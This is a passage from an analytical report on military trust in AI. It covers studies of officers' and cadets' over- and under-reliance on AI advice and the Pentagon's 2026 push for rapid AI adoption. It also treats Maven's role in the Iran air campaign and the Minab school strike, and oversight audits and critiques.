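The second was a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine invented AI systems, giving more than 800 ratings, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

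| Feature of the invented system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Nearly all the average trust ratings lie on the trusting side of the midpoint, although Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical. Trust also rose with precision, as it should. The results cannot show whether the officers trusted AI too little, because the systems were hypothetical and had no track record to compare with the ratings.

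A November 2023 follow-up with nearly 500 cadets in university officer training found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. Too much trust may be a bigger worry than too little among these future officers.

All of these surveys measure stated trust, which can differ greatly from how much people rely on a system when they use it. Officers who say they distrust a system may still accept its answer when they are tired and have forty more to review. Others may rate the same system as excellent but check everything it produces, because a mistake could end their careers.

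### What people do with a machine's advice

Some experiments do measure reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, all civilians, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could take them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much. It is uncertain whether they do, since most civilians have no military training and no prospect of using such a tool in combat.

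Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds to classify each one. Participants then received advice in most rounds and could change their answer.

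Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier rounds, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate either way. The cadets' behaviour is what the NSCAI commissioners hoped for when they called for "justified confidence". Yet general trust in AI was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire would not have shown most of the difference in behaviour.

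Training may not explain the whole difference between the cadets and the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also did better on the practice task, answering 77 percent correctly compared with the civilians' 52 percent, though the statistical analysis adjusts for this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

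One result seems to support the claim that soldiers trust AI too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 45.1 percent. They caution that this measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

The figure may also include many cadets who had nothing to correct. The paper says the analysis covers easier trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier trials each and a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser, there would be about 524 trials before any such selection. The paper reports 516. The total therefore seems likely to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

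The advice was also no better than a coin toss, because the cadets were choosing between friend and enemy and the experimenters made the advice right half the time, at random. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have lost nothing overall. But the cadets did not know this, and it would have been reasonable to give some weight to an adviser described as well tested.

The experiment also used a scripted recommendation rather than a current AI model, which can explain its answers in fluent prose. Such explanations might help operators catch the model's mistakes, but they could also make wrong answers more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poorly designed explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

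### Deaths from too much trust and too little

Trusting automation too much has already contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human errors made things worse, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which a sceptical operator would have had to go against.

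The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake, and Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of how rejecting a machine's correct output can cause harm. These accidents show that both errors can be deadly, but they don't show which is more common.

Harm from under-trust, like harm from delay, is easy to miss because there may be no record that an operator ignored a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that people tend to blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. Under-trust could therefore be more common than recorded cases suggest.

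Better software won't necessarily solve over-trust. A review of earlier experiments, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People have less reason to stay alert when a machine is almost always right. Caution that made sense with Maven in 2017 could be under-trust with a much better system, but that system's users may also stop checking its output.

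### How a study could show under-trust

To test whether soldiers trust AI too little, a study would have to compare how much operators rely on a tool they already have with the tool's known reliability in the same conditions. Each operator would record an answer before seeing the machine's, and then a final answer. The researchers would need to establish the correct answer in each case and record the conditions, the time spent checking and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Running a new tool alongside a unit's normal procedure would provide much of this information.

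The most useful cases are those where the operator and the machine disagree. In the invented example of the image-recognition tool, the analyst is right on 80 of 100 images and the tool on 90 in the conditions its makers tested. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tool alone is right on 18 images and the analyst alone on 8, so an analyst who always kept their own answer would be trusting the tool too little. In snow, where the tool gets only 55 right, it alone is right on 11 images and the analyst alone on 36, so analysts usually do better to keep their own answer. If the researchers mixed the two sets of images, they would see that the analyst never followed the tool but could not tell when that was a mistake.

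## What happened when the Pentagon put speed of adoption first?

Much of the adoption-first argument became official policy in January 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment", but AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend.

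### The January strategy

Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The "blockers" he listed include rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, contracting and hiring. The board can therefore waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but it cannot change the budget categories that Schmidt complained about in 2018.

He also ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to get the newest commercial models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Seven "pace-setting projects" were to show what the new approach could do. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million staff. Each project had six months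 to produce a first demonstration with its intended users.

The strategy met several of the camp's demands. Offices that refuse a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, which gives commanders a strong reason to include it, as NSCAI had wanted. Every service chief and combatant commander had to name an AI Integration Lead. The post resembles the "AI Operational Advocate" in NSCAI's draft report, but Hegseth assigned the leads to develop new ways of fighting with AI, not to tell commanders when their staff are misusing it.

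Hegseth largely left out NSCAI's condition of "justified confidence". He set no standard of reliability that a model must meet before troops depend on it, and he mentioned testing only as a possible blocker. He asked for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and said future funding would depend mainly on these. Effects on missions are worth measuring but much harder to measure than use. If officials rely on usage figures instead, a tool that operators trust too much will score better than one they check carefully.

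### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive covering the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay".

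The assurance pillar restores part of what the January strategy left out. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They also had to create a training curriculum covering AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. Trump set a 90-day deadline for updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews after that. The public text does not include the declaration on nuclear launch that NSCAI had wanted.

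The memorandum's rules on suppliers are firmer than its plans for testing. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. By contrast, a planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

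### Advisers, ethics and suppliers

On 29 January, three weeks after the strategy appeared, Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, an older panel of technical advisers. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". In a later release, the department reported 33 appointments and gave the new board its first tasks, which concern a missile test site in the Pacific and the delivery of software.

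Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* notes that the January strategy never mentions the 2020 AI ethics principles. Hegseth did not repeal them, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. His section on "Responsible AI" instead bars models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon had 180 days to include the words "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI services.

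That clause leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers as the main check on how the military uses a model. Defense One notes that the administration had already replaced several of the top military lawyers. It had also cut the office that oversees operational testing. Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and staffing later only partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cut need not matter, because the armed services do the first round of testing themselves and have every reason to protect their own people. The official thought the leadership was right to attack duplication in testing but was "probably implementing it in the dumbest way possible".

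The strategy's view of suppliers soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic insisted on limits that would keep Claude out of fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic went to court, and according to the Brennan Center it argues that the label violates due process and the First Amendment.

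On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) reports that it added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil at the end of August. Having more suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one, but its testers also have more models to evaluate.

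### Maven in the war against Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February, seven weeks after the strategy. The military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapon, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

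The best-supported figure is the total number of targets struck. On 8 April the White House said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the same number and said the operation had "leveraged" Maven to conduct the strikes, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Neither statement gives the number of targets that Maven found or proposed. Some accounts give the figure as 13,000 strikes, which is a different count because one target may take several strikes.

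The figure for the opening day is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But a source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. Both accounts could be true, since a summary of reports can determine which sites an officer considers.

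There is good evidence that the military adopted Maven widely, which a force sceptical of AI would not have done. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Token counts exaggerate the number of people involved, because an automated agent can process far more text than a person. But Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September every combatant command was using Maven, and that staff were also applying it to logistics and budgets.

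None of these numbers measures how often Maven was right. A count of targets struck includes the mistaken ones. If one in a hundred had been a mistake, the 13,000 targets would have included 130 mistakes.

Speed alone does not prove that officers failed to check the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours of work, which 14 people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Planners may also have checked many of the opening targets before the war. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review because the Pentagon has not published how many people did it, how long they took or how often they rejected a target.

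The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The corps's small targeting cell did the work of a far larger one, so it gained speed with software that was much worse than its users at recognising objects. The software may have improved greatly since. A mislabelled image also does not necessarily lead to a bad strike, because officers have other intelligence and may catch the error.

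### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, and most of the people they killed were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from about 150 to 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had long ago become a school. Klare also writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that the error was probably human and not the result of new technology.

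In September Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline overstates the case, because AI was only one of the causes the officials named and the Pentagon has not published a finding. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

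These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that works perfectly will still propose a school as a target if its records describe the building as a barracks. If officers then accepted the proposal because it came from the system, the case would involve both bad data and over-trust. Whether they did is not established. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but these were still unpublished in late October.

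### The October audit

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's oversight of AI. It says the Pentagon created its Responsible AI programme partly to speed up adoption. A 2022 plan said the programme would build trust and so overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy". Hegseth's strategy relies instead on removing rules to speed up adoption.

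The office in charge of the programme had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

A council that coordinates the work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that Air Force officials had trouble finding out what other parts of the Pentagon were doing while they set up their own oversight during the gap. Weak oversight probably slowed adoption in this case, because an office has to develop its own procedure when it can't copy one that already works.

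GAO also asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding it, and three did not know whether they would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February, so these 10 cannot represent them all.

The audit provides limited evidence about the 2026 policy because its survey ran from June to August 2025 and the council had lapsed and resumed before Hegseth wrote his strategy. It mostly describes the already weak oversight that existed when he ordered the acceleration. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

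### Kane and Chaudhry's warning

Jordan Kane, a former adviser to Congress, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accept much of the case for speed. They say that the barriers removed over the previous 18 months "were long overdue for removal". But they argue that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computing power, data and test facilities to absorb a new model every few months, and that a board that can waive rules cannot supply them.

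They expect operators to defer to an untested language model at first, because it writes fluently and gives exact coordinates. Nobody has mapped the conditions in which the model fails, so operators cannot tell when to be careful. After enough failures, operators would stop trusting the model and work around it, and the Pentagon would lose the adoption it was hurrying to achieve.

The evidence for early over-trust is the stronger part of Kane and Chaudhry's argument. Besides the Patriot accidents of 2003, they cite +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 percent, yet reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

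They give no example of a unit that adopted a model and later abandoned it. To reject a model, operators must also find out that it was wrong, which is especially hard after an air strike. Over-trust might therefore last longest in targeting, where it does the most harm.

Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their progress by mid-August. This reflects poorly on a policy that relies on deadlines. Some AI had still reached staff, who were already using GenAI.mil before the strategy appeared. Slow security approval may partly explain the delay. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported getting a system approved in less than six months.

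They would speed up these security approvals, which cover the danger a program poses to its network. But they would keep a separate test of whether the model does its job, repeat it for every new version and compare the results with those of human analysts. They want Congress to pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories. Congress had already authorised a testing "sandbox", an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

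### The case for keeping up the pace

Pentagon leaders reply that delay is also dangerous. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon now treats barriers to testing, data and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. AFCEA reported that even after the Iran campaign, Stanley told an intelligence conference it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

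Stanley said that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone. He wants teams in which the machine processes the data and a person supplies context and legal judgement, which is close to what NSCAI recommended. But he gave no error rates for such teams, and a person can correct a machine only if they have enough time and information to disagree with it.

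There is also a safety argument for the 30-day rule. New models often make fewer mistakes than the ones they replace, so a year of review can leave troops with the worse tool. The argument works well for drafting and searching documents, where users can compare the two versions and go back to the old one. It is weaker for targeting, because a model that is better on average may fail in situations the old one handled, and operators who had learned the old model's faults must learn the new one's.

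The Carnegie Endowment researchers support faster adoption and want the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk, but they say it should modernise testing and oversight, not eliminate them. Some members of Congress are moving in a similar direction with a bipartisan Senate bill, introduced in the autumn, that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

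Hegseth has kept pushing for speed. Bot Mutiny reports that on 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, along with a study led by Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Luckey is a founder of Anduril, where Brose was an executive.
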